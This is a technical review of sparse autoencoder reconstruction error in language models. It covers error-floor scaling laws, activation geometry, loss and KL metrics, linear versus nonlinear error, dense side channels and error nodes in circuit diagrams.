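| Active latents | 131,072 latents | 16 million latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
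| 512 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Halving the error above the floor takes about 70 times as many latents when 32 are active, and about 23 times as many when 128 are active. At 16 million latents, the floor already makes up most of the error in every row.

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor on the error, since a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything. They added the constant because the formula fitted much better with it. They tentatively suggest that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, and that the least structured part may be plain noise. To measure how well SAEs reconstruct noise, they trained dictionaries on random 768-dimensional vectors. The error fell with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small, whose activations have similar dimensionality. Doubling the dictionary therefore cut the error by about 3% on noise and 16%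 on real activations. A component of the error that shrinks this slowly would look like a floor over any range of dictionary sizes that researchers can practically test.

A dictionary's latents may still be changing when its error curve goes flat. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, when training compute is limited, the error can seem to have converged while dictionaries trained from different random seeds still differ.

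### The shape of the activations

For two years the evidence for the formula came from a single layer of GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues fitted the power law separately at every layer of the two Gemma models and asked whether the shape of the activations explains the differences between layers. They treated the activations at each layer as points near a curved surface. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions along it, and its curvature is how quickly it bends away from a flat approximation.

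The error should depend on both the number of latents in the dictionary and the number that can be active at once. For example, suppose all activations lie on a circle in a plane, and the dictionary can use only one latent at a time. With eight evenly spaced latents, every activation is within 22.5 degrees of the nearest one, and the average squared error is about 5% of the squared length. With 80 latents, it is about 0.05%. A second active latent would remove the error, because two directions are enough to reach any point in the plane.

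Covering a surface this finely takes far more latents when it has more dimensions. Halving the gaps between neighbouring latents takes twice as many latents on a circle but $2^{15}$ (about 33,000) times as many on a 15-dimensional surface. The number of active latents needed to capture the bending also grows. Zaher and colleagues put it at $d + d(d+1)/2$ for a surface of intrinsic dimension $d$, which is 2 for the circle and 135 for $d = 15$. Most SAEs with an L0 of 50 would have too few active latents for the 15-dimensional surface.

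To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, they built 150 artificial surfaces in which the two varied independently, and trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on each. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the SAEs got wider, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature explained more of the variation in the error left at the largest width (51%, compared with 23% for dimension). The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

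In the Gemma models, the researchers had to estimate curvature from the activations. At each point they fitted a flat piece to the 30 nearest neighbours and another to the 200 nearest, and recorded how much more variance the second fit missed. This number predicted most of the variation between layers in how fast the error fell. In Gemma 2 9B it explained 87% of the variation when they predicted each layer from the others. When they held out whole blocks of neighbouring layers, geometry predicted the missing layers better than any curve based on depth alone. This comparison matters because curvature changes steadily through the network, so depth might have explained the same pattern.

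There is much less evidence about the floor itself. Most layers in Gemma Scope have SAEs of only two widths, and two points are not enough to distinguish a slow decline from a floor, so Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at only six layers, three in each model. Within each model, the floors ranked in the same order as curvature and intrinsic dimension. If the order were random, this would happen in both models about once in 36 times. This result is suggestive and fits the results on artificial surfaces, but nobody has yet predicted the floor at every layer.

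Adding a floor to the formula changed the exponents at the three layers of Gemma 2 2B from a range of 0.12 to 0.23 to a range of 0.38 to 0.40. So the layers where width seemed to help least in this model were mostly layers with a higher floor, and the underlying rate was nearly the same at all three.

Undertraining could explain part of the flattening. The widest SAEs in Gemma Scope received less training relative to their size, and in the first two layers of the 9B model, a dictionary with 128,000 latents had a larger error than one with 16,000. Zaher and colleagues removed such points before fitting floors, but this did not remove milder undertraining from the data.

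The error on a circle keeps shrinking as the latents get closer together, even with only one active. This contradicts an appendix argument by Zaher and colleagues that curvature sets an error floor even with infinitely many latents, if too few are active at once. In their conclusion, they claim more cautiously that extra width reduces the remainder "only slowly over the widths we can train", and they leave the infinite case open. Even so, the remainder would be hard to remove by training bigger dictionaries. If curvature is the cause, some of the remainder is structured activity that lies on a curve, rather than noise or rare features. Engels and colleagues instead tested how much of the remainder a linear map can predict.

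### Running the model on reconstructions

None of this shows whether the missing variance affects the model's predictions. To find out, researchers replace the original activations with the reconstruction during the forward pass, the computation that turns text into predictions. They usually do this in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

Researchers run the model normally up to the chosen layer and take the activation $x$ at each token. They replace each $x$ with $\hat{x}$, its reconstruction by the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and run the remaining layers on the reconstructions alone. They then compare the resulting cross-entropy loss with that of the unmodified model.

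A rise in loss of, say, 0.5 is hard to interpret by itself, so many papers convert it into a share called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}}$$

The ablated loss is the model's loss when researchers remove the activation, usually by setting it to zero. A perfect dictionary scores 100%, and one that does no better than ablation scores 0%. The 21% and 5.5% that Bricken and colleagues reported are shortfalls from 100%, so their two dictionaries scored 79% and 94.5%.

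The score depends heavily on the ablation. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.5. If zeroing the activation raises the loss to 13, the dictionary recovers 9.5 of 10 points, or 95%. If a milder ablation raises the loss only to 4, the same dictionary recovers 50%. Zeroing the residual stream is one of the most drastic ablations, because it deletes everything the earlier layers have computed. Gao and colleagues note that even a dictionary that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can get a high score this way.

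Loss has a further blind spot, since it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Two models that each give the right token 40% have the same loss, even if one spreads the remaining 60% over sensible alternatives and the other over nonsense. Researchers therefore also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole list of probabilities before and after the splice:

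$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

$P(t)$ is the original model's probability for token $t$ and $Q(t)$ is the probability after the splice. The result is zero only when the two lists are identical.

Gao and colleagues found that FVU predicted this damage well among TopK SAEs at one layer with a fixed L0, where wider dictionaries had lower errors and did less damage. They found no clear relationship across the layers of GPT-2 small. The final layers had smaller normalised errors than the layers before them, but replacing their activations did more harm. The long activations at the first position were the easiest to reconstruct, yet replacing activations with their reconstructions hurt predictions more at layers where these first-position activations were unusually long. This is probably because other tokens' attention relies on these long vectors, so even a small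 relative error can disturb it.

### How much training compute GPT-4 loses

To avoid choosing an ablation, Gao and colleagues converted the increase in loss into training compute. Language models predict better when trained with more compute, so any given loss corresponds to some amount of compute. When the researchers spliced their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, into GPT-4, the resulting loss corresponded to 10% of GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* also reports this roughly tenfold reduction.

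The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure. Both figures describe the same increase in loss. If zeroing the activations raised the loss by 10, for example, the unrecovered 1.8% would be an increase of 0.18. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even an increase that small can cancel most of the benefit of a very large training run.

The compute figure is easier to grasp than a share of recovered loss, but it comes from one layer and from texts only 64 tokens long. The spliced model may also behave differently from a smaller GPT-4, because the SAE may have removed a few abilities completely and left others almost intact. The figure measures only what the dictionary failed to reconstruct, so it doesn't account for latents that lack a reliable label.

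Gao and colleagues tried to account for label quality in a test on GPT-2 small. An automatic method described each latent as a set of short token patterns, such as a particular word followed by any token and then a comma. They replaced the latents' real activations with the ones these descriptions predicted, decoded the result and inserted it into the model. This explained more of GPT-2 small than pairs of neighbouring tokens alone would, though that is a weak baseline. The method can express only very simple patterns, so better descriptions would presumably recover more. Still, much of the model's performance depended on activity that the dictionary had captured but the descriptions had not.

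OpenAI suggested that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. The team's formula suggests that size alone is unlikely to be enough, since it predicts that a trillion latents, with 32 active, would still leave a normalised error of 0.22. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the data, and the formula must fail at some point if an infinite dictionary can reconstruct everything.

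### Do SAE errors do more harm than random ones?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors in the residual stream of GPT-2 small changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size. He replaced each activation with its SAE reconstruction and measured the KL divergence from the model's original predictions, then repeated the test with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological and suggested that SAEs were missing something systematic that the model uses.

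*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports that the result puzzled other interpretability researchers. One possible explanation was that the random points disturbed the model too little to be a fair comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas a random error spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. If the later layers responded to only 77 of those directions, about 90% of a random error's squared length would have no effect. An error of the same length in the directions where real activations vary most would disturb the model more, whether or not an SAE had produced it.

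Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had already tried a more realistic comparison, although they did not test SAE errors. They moved an activation towards either another real activation or a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The model's output changed after a smaller move towards the real activation, which they took as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to real feature directions.

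Lee and Heimersheim then found a flaw in that comparison. Moving from an activation $x$ towards a target $t$ also removes part of $x$. Halfway there, the vector is $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 t$, so every feature of the original text has half its strength. An SAE error need not weaken those features, so Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations, $t_1 - t_2$, which leaves $x$ in place. If activations are sums of features, this difference is too, although some of its features have negative strengths.

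With the new baseline, pushes based on real activations had almost the same effect as pushes based on matched random vectors. The earlier difference apparently came mostly from removing the original activation. Heimersheim and Mendel's post now has a note expressing less confidence in its result.

Lee and Heimersheim also repeated Gurnee's test on about two million tokens and confirmed that SAE errors do much more harm than evenly spread noise. But the errors were no longer pathological when compared with the realistic baselines. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values changed the predictions about as much as the baseline did. The match was looser at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. Engels and colleagues say that the effect disappears, which slightly overstates the layer-by-layer results.

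Gurnee's measurement remains valid, but it is not evidence that SAEs make unusually harmful mistakes. Any error of the same size would do similar harm if it lay in the directions where GPT-2's activations normally vary. Those directions also carry much of the information the model uses, so the part that SAEs leave out is harder to dismiss than evenly spread noise would be.

The exchange also leaves open whether the errors consist of missing features or of features with the wrong strengths. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found signs that SAE latents describe activations incompletely. Real activations sit on plateaus, meaning that small changes to them barely affect the output. Artificial activations built from SAE latents lacked these plateaus, even when their statistics resembled those of real ones.

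Researchers can also reduce the effect of the errors without making them smaller. They train end-to-end SAEs to preserve the model's output rather than its activations. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs generally have large reconstruction errors but a low KL divergence, so they leave out more of the model when measured by FVU but less when measured by their effect on its predictions. Some may do this by sending the computation along a different path through the later layers, in which case the output would match but the explanation would be wrong.

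## What the reconstruction error is made of

An SAE's reconstruction error can include features the SAE hasn't learned, dense activity that no small set of latents can capture, and mistakes in the strengths and directions of its latents. A larger dictionary should mainly help with the unlearned features. Engels and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart by measuring how much of the error a linear function of the activation could predict.

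### Predicting the error from the activation

They used 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma SAEs came from Gemma Scope, which offers many widths and sparsities at a few layers. The team ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each and dropped the first 200 tokens of every text, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

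One regression predicts the squared length of the error $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$, which is a single number:

$$\|e(x)\|^2 \approx a^\top x + a_0$$

The prediction's R², the share of the variation in the target that it explained, was between 70% and 95% and was lowest in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's length, did much worse, except in the first few layers, where the token's identity did better.

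A harder task is to predict the error vector itself, including its direction:

$$e(x) \approx Bx + b_0$$

Here R² ranged from 15% to 72%, and it was lower for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. Engels and colleagues call the predicted part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short, so they checked whether the matrix $B$ was merely correcting this shrinkage. If it were, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

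The paper's abstract describes this result as "about half" of the error vector. Shi and colleagues point out that the R² is an average over coordinates, which can differ from the share of the total error that $B$ predicts. Suppose the error has two coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and $B$ predicts 20% of the variance in the first and 80% in the second. The average R² is 50%, but $B$ predicts only about 21% of the total variance.

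A few huge activations probably did not distort these figures. Delisle and Tan found that excluding the dominant direction typically raises the FVU of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries by only 2% to 5% of its value.

The remaining regression predicts a large SAE's error on each token from a small SAE's error on the same token:

$$\|e_{\text{large}}(x)\|^2 \approx c\,\|e_{\text{small}}(x)\|^2$$

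The fit was close, but it got worse as the difference in size grew. Engels and colleagues also split the errors on 100 tokens into linear and nonlinear parts. As the dictionaries got wider, the linear error shrank while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same.

### Nonlinear error and dictionary width

To see whether this holds on average, they measured how much of the activation's variance remains unexplained when the linear prediction is added to the reconstruction:

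$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx + b_0\big)$$

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this quantity was roughly constant across dictionary widths at a fixed L0, and it fell as L0 rose.

The curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the total error at layer 20, for SAEs with about 60 active latents, shows what this would mean. With $n$ latents, the FVU is

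$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

This gives a total error of 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for about a million. In the smaller dictionary, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal, at roughly 0.155 each. If the nonlinear error stays at that level in the larger dictionary, the whole improvement comes from the linear error, which falls to about 0.065. Even an infinitely wide dictionary would then have a total error of 0.186, made up of all the nonlinear error and about 0.03 of linear error.

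They therefore doubt that wider dictionaries can remove the remainder. A larger dictionary should leave fewer features unlearned, so a part of the error that does not shrink as the dictionary grows probably consists of something else. But the argument relies on extrapolating from two middle layers. At the four other layers they examined, $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ seemed to fall somewhat as width increased, although Gemma Scope has too few SAEs at those layers to be sure.

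### The norm prediction test

Engels and colleagues give a second argument that nonlinear error contains few unlearned features, based on the surprisingly predictable length of the error. Suppose a vector is a sum of perpendicular features with unit directions $y_i$ and strengths $w_i$. Its squared length is $\sum_i w_i^2$. A linear function of the vector with weights $a$ can only produce a sum of the form $\sum_i b_i w_i$, where $b_i = a^\top y_i$.

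These two sums can match exactly if each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$. In both cases $w_i^2 = s_i w_i$, so setting $b_i = s_i$ makes the sums equal. For example, let one feature point along $(1, 0)$ with strength 3 and the other along $(0, 1)$ with strength 2, and set $a = (3, 2)$. When both are present, the vector is $(3, 2)$, and its squared length and the linear prediction are both 13. When only the stronger feature is present, both are 9.

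If strengths vary, the prediction is only approximate. Engels and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between the prediction and the squared length when strengths follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. The 0.73 appears to be an arithmetic slip. Their formula gives 0.90, which makes their case a little stronger. The prediction should also work approximately when features are nearly perpendicular and seldom active together. They confirmed this on SAE reconstructions, which are sums of known directions. The learned formula weighted each latent by roughly its average activation, as the argument implies.

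The test is therefore whether a vector's length behaves like that of a sum of sparse features. Across the 329 SAEs, a linear formula predicted the squared length of the original activations almost perfectly. It predicted the length of the linear error notably better than that of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues infer from this that the nonlinear error contains a smaller proportion of unlearned features.

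A vector can pass this test without containing any sparse features. Suppose activations are normally distributed around a mean of $(10, 0)$, with variance 1 in each coordinate. A linear function of the first coordinate then predicts 99% of the variance in squared length.

A missing feature can also fail the test. Suppose an SAE has learned only one feature of an antipodal pair like those in the toy models of superposition. Both features are rare, equally common, always of strength 1 and never active together. The activation is $+1$ for the learned feature, $-1$ for the missing one and 0 otherwise, so the error is $-1$ when the missing feature is active and 0 otherwise. The best linear prediction of the error is about half the activation, which gives $-\tfrac12$ for the missing feature and, wrongly, $+\tfrac12$ for the learned one. About half the variance of the error therefore counts as nonlinear,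 even though the whole error comes from one ordinary unlearned feature. The nonlinear error has the same length for either feature, so a linear function of the activation cannot predict that length at all.

How often this happens in Gemma is unknown, but the example shows that the second regression sorts errors by whether a linear map can predict them from the activation. A missing feature that overlaps heavily with others may therefore not be counted in the linear error.

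### Training on the errors and putting them back

Engels and colleagues therefore also compared the two parts by training a new SAE on each. The error came from a layer 20 SAE for Gemma 2 9B with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60. The new SAEs had an FVU of about 0.59 on the nonlinear error and 0.54 on the linear error. The researchers then had Llama 3.1 70B describe 1,000 latents from each new SAE and use each description to predict where the latent would be active. The predictions were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the SAE trained on linear error.

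Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from a single original SAE. The new SAE also left more than half of the linear error unexplained. If that error consisted mainly of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would learn, we might expect the new SAE to have explained more of it.

They also tested whether the linear and nonlinear errors each affect the model's predictions. They added one or the other back to the reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each error restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with linear error possibly contributing slightly more. Later layers therefore use at least some of the nonlinear error.

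A comment on the LessWrong post *what is the functional role of sae errors* suggests that the two parts of the error may matter for different reasons. Nonlinear error may matter only because it keeps the activation similar to those the model normally sees. Linear error may instead contain intermediate results that occupy several dimensions but are small in magnitude, so an SAE would need many latents to capture them and its reconstruction would improve little. The loss measurements are compatible with both explanations because they show how much each part helps on average, not which computations use it.

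### Does the SAE create the nonlinear error?

Engels and colleagues hypothesize that the linear error consists mostly of dense activity and features the SAE hasn't learned, and that the nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces when it estimates the features it has learned.

They tested this on artificial data for which they knew the answer. They treated SAE reconstructions as if they were real activations and hid some latents to imitate unlearned features. Then they added random noise to the activations to imitate dense activity, and to the reconstructions to imitate mistakes introduced by the SAE. Their estimate of dense activity correlated at 0.98 with the noise in the activations, and their estimate of introduced mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the reconstructions. But the same method failed on sums of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, where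 the estimated nonlinear error changed with the number of hidden features even without noise. The successful test is also partly circular, because random noise added to a reconstruction can't be predicted from the activation. A real SAE's mistakes depend on the activation, and some of them, such as shrinkage, are largely linear.

If the SAE does introduce the nonlinear error, its encoder is a likely source. It chooses the active latents with one linear map and a simple function, which is fast but can miss the best code. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the resulting loss the amortisation gap, and *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that this type of encoder must have such a gap even where the correct sparse code can be recovered.

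For example, suppose three features point along $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and only one is active at a time, at any strength. An encoder that could compare all three latents would easily choose the right one, but a ReLU encoder computes each latent's value separately. The third latent's response to its own feature is 0.6 times its response to the first feature plus 0.8 times its response to the second, so if it responds correctly to its own feature, it must also respond to at least one of the others.

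Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that searches for a good code for each activation separately. They kept the dictionary and the number of active latents the same. Total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but nonlinear error hardly changed. They attribute this to the search fixing easy linear mistakes such as shrinkage.

This is evidence against the encoder as the main cause, but it isn't conclusive, because gradient pursuit is a greedy algorithm that may not find the best code, and the dictionary had been trained together with the original encoder. Later work has improved encoders during training. Yin and Townsend (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, reduced reconstruction error at the same sparsity in three language models by replacing the encoder's fixed function with a trainable one, which added only 20 numbers to each SAE. *Toward Identifiable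 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes an encoder that revises its code over five steps. A larger encoder may also fail to generalize. In a toy test in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), adding an encoder layer made the recovery of features nearly perfect on familiar data, but the SAE failed completely on a new combination of the same features.

Even a perfect encoder can produce nonlinear error, because choosing a few latents is a nonlinear operation. Suppose an activation consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers with mean zero and the same variance. The dictionary has a latent for the positive and negative direction of each axis, but the SAE can use only one at a time. Its best option is to keep the number with the larger absolute value and drop the other, which leaves an error of about 18% of the total variance. A linear map can predict only 18% of that error, because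 which number is dropped depends on a comparison of their sizes, and a linear map cannot compute that. The other 82% counts as nonlinear, although the activation is random noise with no nonlinear structure. Allowing two active latents would remove the error.

The result is different when dense activity spreads over many directions. If a sparse code keeps a share $s$ of its energy by copying the largest coordinates, a linear map predicts a share $1 - s$ of the error. In the idealised case of Ma and colleagues, 50 latents recover about 10% of the energy in 4,095 directions, so about 90% of the error would be linear. This supports the idea that most dense activity ends up in the linear error, but it also means that dense activity always contributes some nonlinear error. The amount depends on L0, and a better encoder would not remove it. That would fit the findings that nonlinear error falls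 as L0 rises and stays stable under gradient pursuit.

Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error from earlier parts of the model. The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the residual stream at layer 19 and the outputs of an attention block and an MLP block. The researchers used the SAE reconstruction of each of these three components to predict the errors at layer 20. Each reconstruction predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. This could help researchers trace some of the error to labelled latents earlier in the model, but most of it would remain untraced.

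The layer 20 reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction. A linear formula given both the activation and the reconstruction would predict the total error perfectly by subtracting one from the other, without explaining the error.

### SAEs trained on medical text

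The SAE's training data also affects how much of the error is linearly predictable. *Resurrecting the Salmon* tests whether SAEs miss features because they have to cover every subject. The researchers trained SAEs on layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models with about 195,000 medical questions and answers, mostly from multiple-choice exams. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at comparable sparsity. Linear formulas predicted less of their error and less of its length, as one would expect if they had learned features that general SAEs miss.

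The medical SAEs had less total error but a higher $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$, which measures nonlinear error as a share of the activation's variance, not of the total error. The paper describes the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, which is right about the total, but the nonlinear part did not shrink. As an invented example, suppose a general SAE leaves 40% of the variance unexplained and a linear map predicts 60% of that error. Its nonlinear error is then 16% of the variance. If a medical SAE leaves 25% unexplained and a linear map predicts only 20% of that error, its nonlinear error is larger, at 20% of the variance, even though its total error is more than a third smaller.

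Training on one domain therefore seems to reduce linear error but add some nonlinear error. This fits the suspicion that SAEs create some of the nonlinear error themselves, and it makes that error a poor estimate of how much nonlinear structure the model contains. The good reconstruction may also depend on how uniform the texts were. The researchers put all the questions into a standard format, partly so that the SAEs would not have to learn many features for text structure.

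### Giving dense activity its own channel

If part of the activation is dense, researchers don't have to describe it with sparse latents. Engels and colleagues suggested adding a dense side channel to the SAE, a small linear map that carries activity in a few directions without a sparsity constraint. Delisle and Tan tested the simplest version, in which only the dominant direction bypasses the SAE. The error in the other directions fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models, so most of the remaining error in those models must have another source.

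In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues used a 24-dimensional channel at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the two layers where Engels and colleagues found constant nonlinear error. The channel reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. Dense latents are active unusually often, on more than 10% of tokens by the definition in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). As that title indicates, not everyone considers them a fault to fix.

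The activity in the channel is very important to the model, and removing it made the cross-entropy loss 7.5 times as high. Removing the 24 directions with the most variance made the loss only 2.8 times as high, even though the two sets of directions nearly coincide, so the small difference between them apparently matters a great deal. Ordinary SAEs also represent this activity, but they spread it over many latents. When Deng and colleagues removed the 787 sparse latents most closely aligned with the channel, the loss was only 2.9 times as high.

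Side channels can also help when researchers replace parts of the model. The skip transcoders in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) add a linear map from the input of an MLP block directly to its output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

Skip transcoders approximate the block better than ordinary transcoders, and their latents are equally interpretable. *ReSAE* (2026) describes a related method that removes a linearly predictable component from the activations before training the SAE and restores it afterwards. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones, but the model's predictions degraded less when SAE reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once.

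A side channel lowers the error without necessarily explaining more of the model. An SAE with an unrestricted linear channel could copy the activation, which would reduce the FVU to zero and explain nothing. Limiting the channel to 24 of 2,304 dimensions prevents this, but what passes through it is still unlabeled. The linear error is unlabeled too. For Gemma 2 9B, the matrix $B$ that predicts it has nearly 13 million entries, and Shi and colleagues stress that such a prediction identifies structure in the error, not interpretable features. Someone would still have to work out what the directions in $B$ or in a side channel represent, which the skip transcoder paper leaves for future work.

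## Unlabelled error nodes in circuit diagrams

A circuit diagram traces how a model gets from a prompt to its next token. It has a node for each active latent and an arrow wherever one node affects another. The diagram usually spans many layers, and no dictionary reconstructs its layer exactly. Researchers therefore add an unlabelled error node at each layer to carry the reconstruction error. With these nodes included, the diagram reproduces the model's output exactly, and the unexplained computation is whatever passes through them.

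### One path through a latent and one through an error node

Wherever researchers insert a dictionary, they write the activation as

$$x = \mathrm{decode}(a) + e$$

Here $a$ is the list of latent activations, $\mathrm{decode}(a)$ is the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and $e$ is the error. Researchers run the model on the prompt, compute $e = x - \mathrm{decode}(a)$, and add $e$ back to the reconstruction. The sum is $x$ by definition, so the output stays the same however bad the dictionary is. Even a dictionary of random directions would give a diagram that reproduces the model's output exactly, although the error nodes would supply nearly all of $x$.

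For example, suppose the activation is $(3, 2)$ and the only active latent, labelled "plural noun", points along the first axis. Its activation is 3, so the error is $(0, 2)$. A latent in a later layer reads the activation with weights $(1, 2)$, so its input is $3 + 4 = 7$. The diagram shows this as an arrow of 3 from the "plural noun" latent and an arrow of 4 from the error node. Researchers can trace the first arrow further back by finding what activated the "plural noun" latent, and may arrive at the word "girls" in the prompt. They cannot trace the second arrow past the error node, because error nodes have no incoming arrows in the diagrams of Ameisen and colleagues.

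The results of experiments on the diagram also depend on how researchers treat $e$. If they remove the "plural noun" latent and hold $e$ at its original value, the later latent still receives 4. But in the real model, the error depends on the activation. A prompt with a singular noun might produce the activation $(0, 0.5)$, and the later latent would receive only 1. A diagram with a fixed error node can therefore match the model exactly on one prompt and still wrongly predict the effects of a change.

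### Removing error nodes from sparse feature circuits

Samuel Marks and colleagues developed an early method for drawing such diagrams, which they called sparse feature circuits. They used separate SAEs for each layer's residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. One of their tasks was verb agreement. After "The girls that the assistants hate", for example, the model should prefer a plural verb such as "go" to the singular "goes". They measured this preference, $m$, as the difference between the two verbs' logits, the scores the model turns into probabilities.

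To find the important nodes, they estimated how much $m$ would change if a node took the value it has on a matching prompt with a singular subject. They kept the nodes with large effects and tested this circuit by replacing every other node's activation with its average. Their faithfulness score is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's preference, $m(C)$ is the preference when only the circuit is intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when every node has its average value. The score is 1 if the circuit alone does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the averages. Faithfulness collapsed when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes of the residual stream, but fell much less when they removed those of the attention and MLP outputs.

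Researchers who later repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B found the same pattern, but they also found that the average faithfulness score can be misleading. On many prompts the full model hardly preferred the right verb, so the denominator was close to zero and the score could be very large. For example, if $m(\varnothing) = 0.5$, $m(M) = 0.6$ and $m(C) = 1$, the score is 5. They therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident, and the average score of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the prompts in this new average and failed almost completely on the rest.

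### What the error nodes contributed to verb agreement

The same researchers then investigated what the error nodes were doing. In the verb agreement circuit, the most influential error nodes were at the last word ("hate" in the example), and arrows linked them to one another across many layers. These nodes seemed to lead towards a latent for plural subjects at layer 18. The researchers suspected that the error nodes carried intermediate steps in computing this latent, and that an SAE trained on one layer would not pick up these steps as a feature because they were spread over several layers.

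To test this, they replaced the residual stream's error nodes at the last word, in all but the final two layers, with their averages. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored selected latents to their values from an undisturbed run, while keeping the error nodes at their averages. Restoring only the plural-subject latent did not repair the behaviour, as it should have if the error nodes served only to compute that latent. Restoring about 25 of the most important latents in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the variant of the experiment.

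Most of the error nodes' influence on this task therefore seems to pass through latents that the SAEs did find. This could be because the error nodes contain intermediate steps, or because they contain ordinary features that the earlier dictionaries missed, which could feed the same latents. The test is also rather easy to pass, because by layer 18 some latents already encode whether the subject is plural, so restoring them would repair many kinds of earlier damage.

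No single error node caused the damage. Removing a few neighbouring ones in the early layers had little effect, but removing every error node from layer 11 to layer 18 lowered faithfulness to about 0.3. Other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a small ablation, so the early error nodes may matter more than this suggests.

A commenter objected that the researchers had removed the whole error at once, so they could not tell what caused the damage. The removal could have deleted intermediate steps, which might be in the error's linear part, or it could only have given later layers unfamiliar activations, which would point to the nonlinear part.

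The researchers replied that replacing only the error nodes' values with those from the other prompt pushed the model towards the other verb. An error that merely kept activations normal would not carry information about the subject. The commenter agreed that this made unfamiliar activations a much weaker explanation, though both explanations could be partly true. Running the restoration experiment separately on each part of the error would help settle the question.

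### Completeness and replacement scores

Marks and colleagues test circuits for whole tasks. Ameisen and colleagues instead draw each diagram for a single prompt and score how much of it runs through error nodes. They replace the MLP blocks with either an ordinary transcoder for each layer or a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

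Without error nodes, these replacements are far from exact. In an 18-layer research model, a replacement using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents matched the original model's next token on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for GPT-2 small. With the error nodes added, the replacement matches the original exactly on every prompt.

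To compute the scores, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the arrows and scale them so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. They put the results in a matrix $A$. The strength of a path is the product of its arrows, and the sum over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The entries of $B$ give each node's influence on the output, counting indirect routes as well as direct ones.

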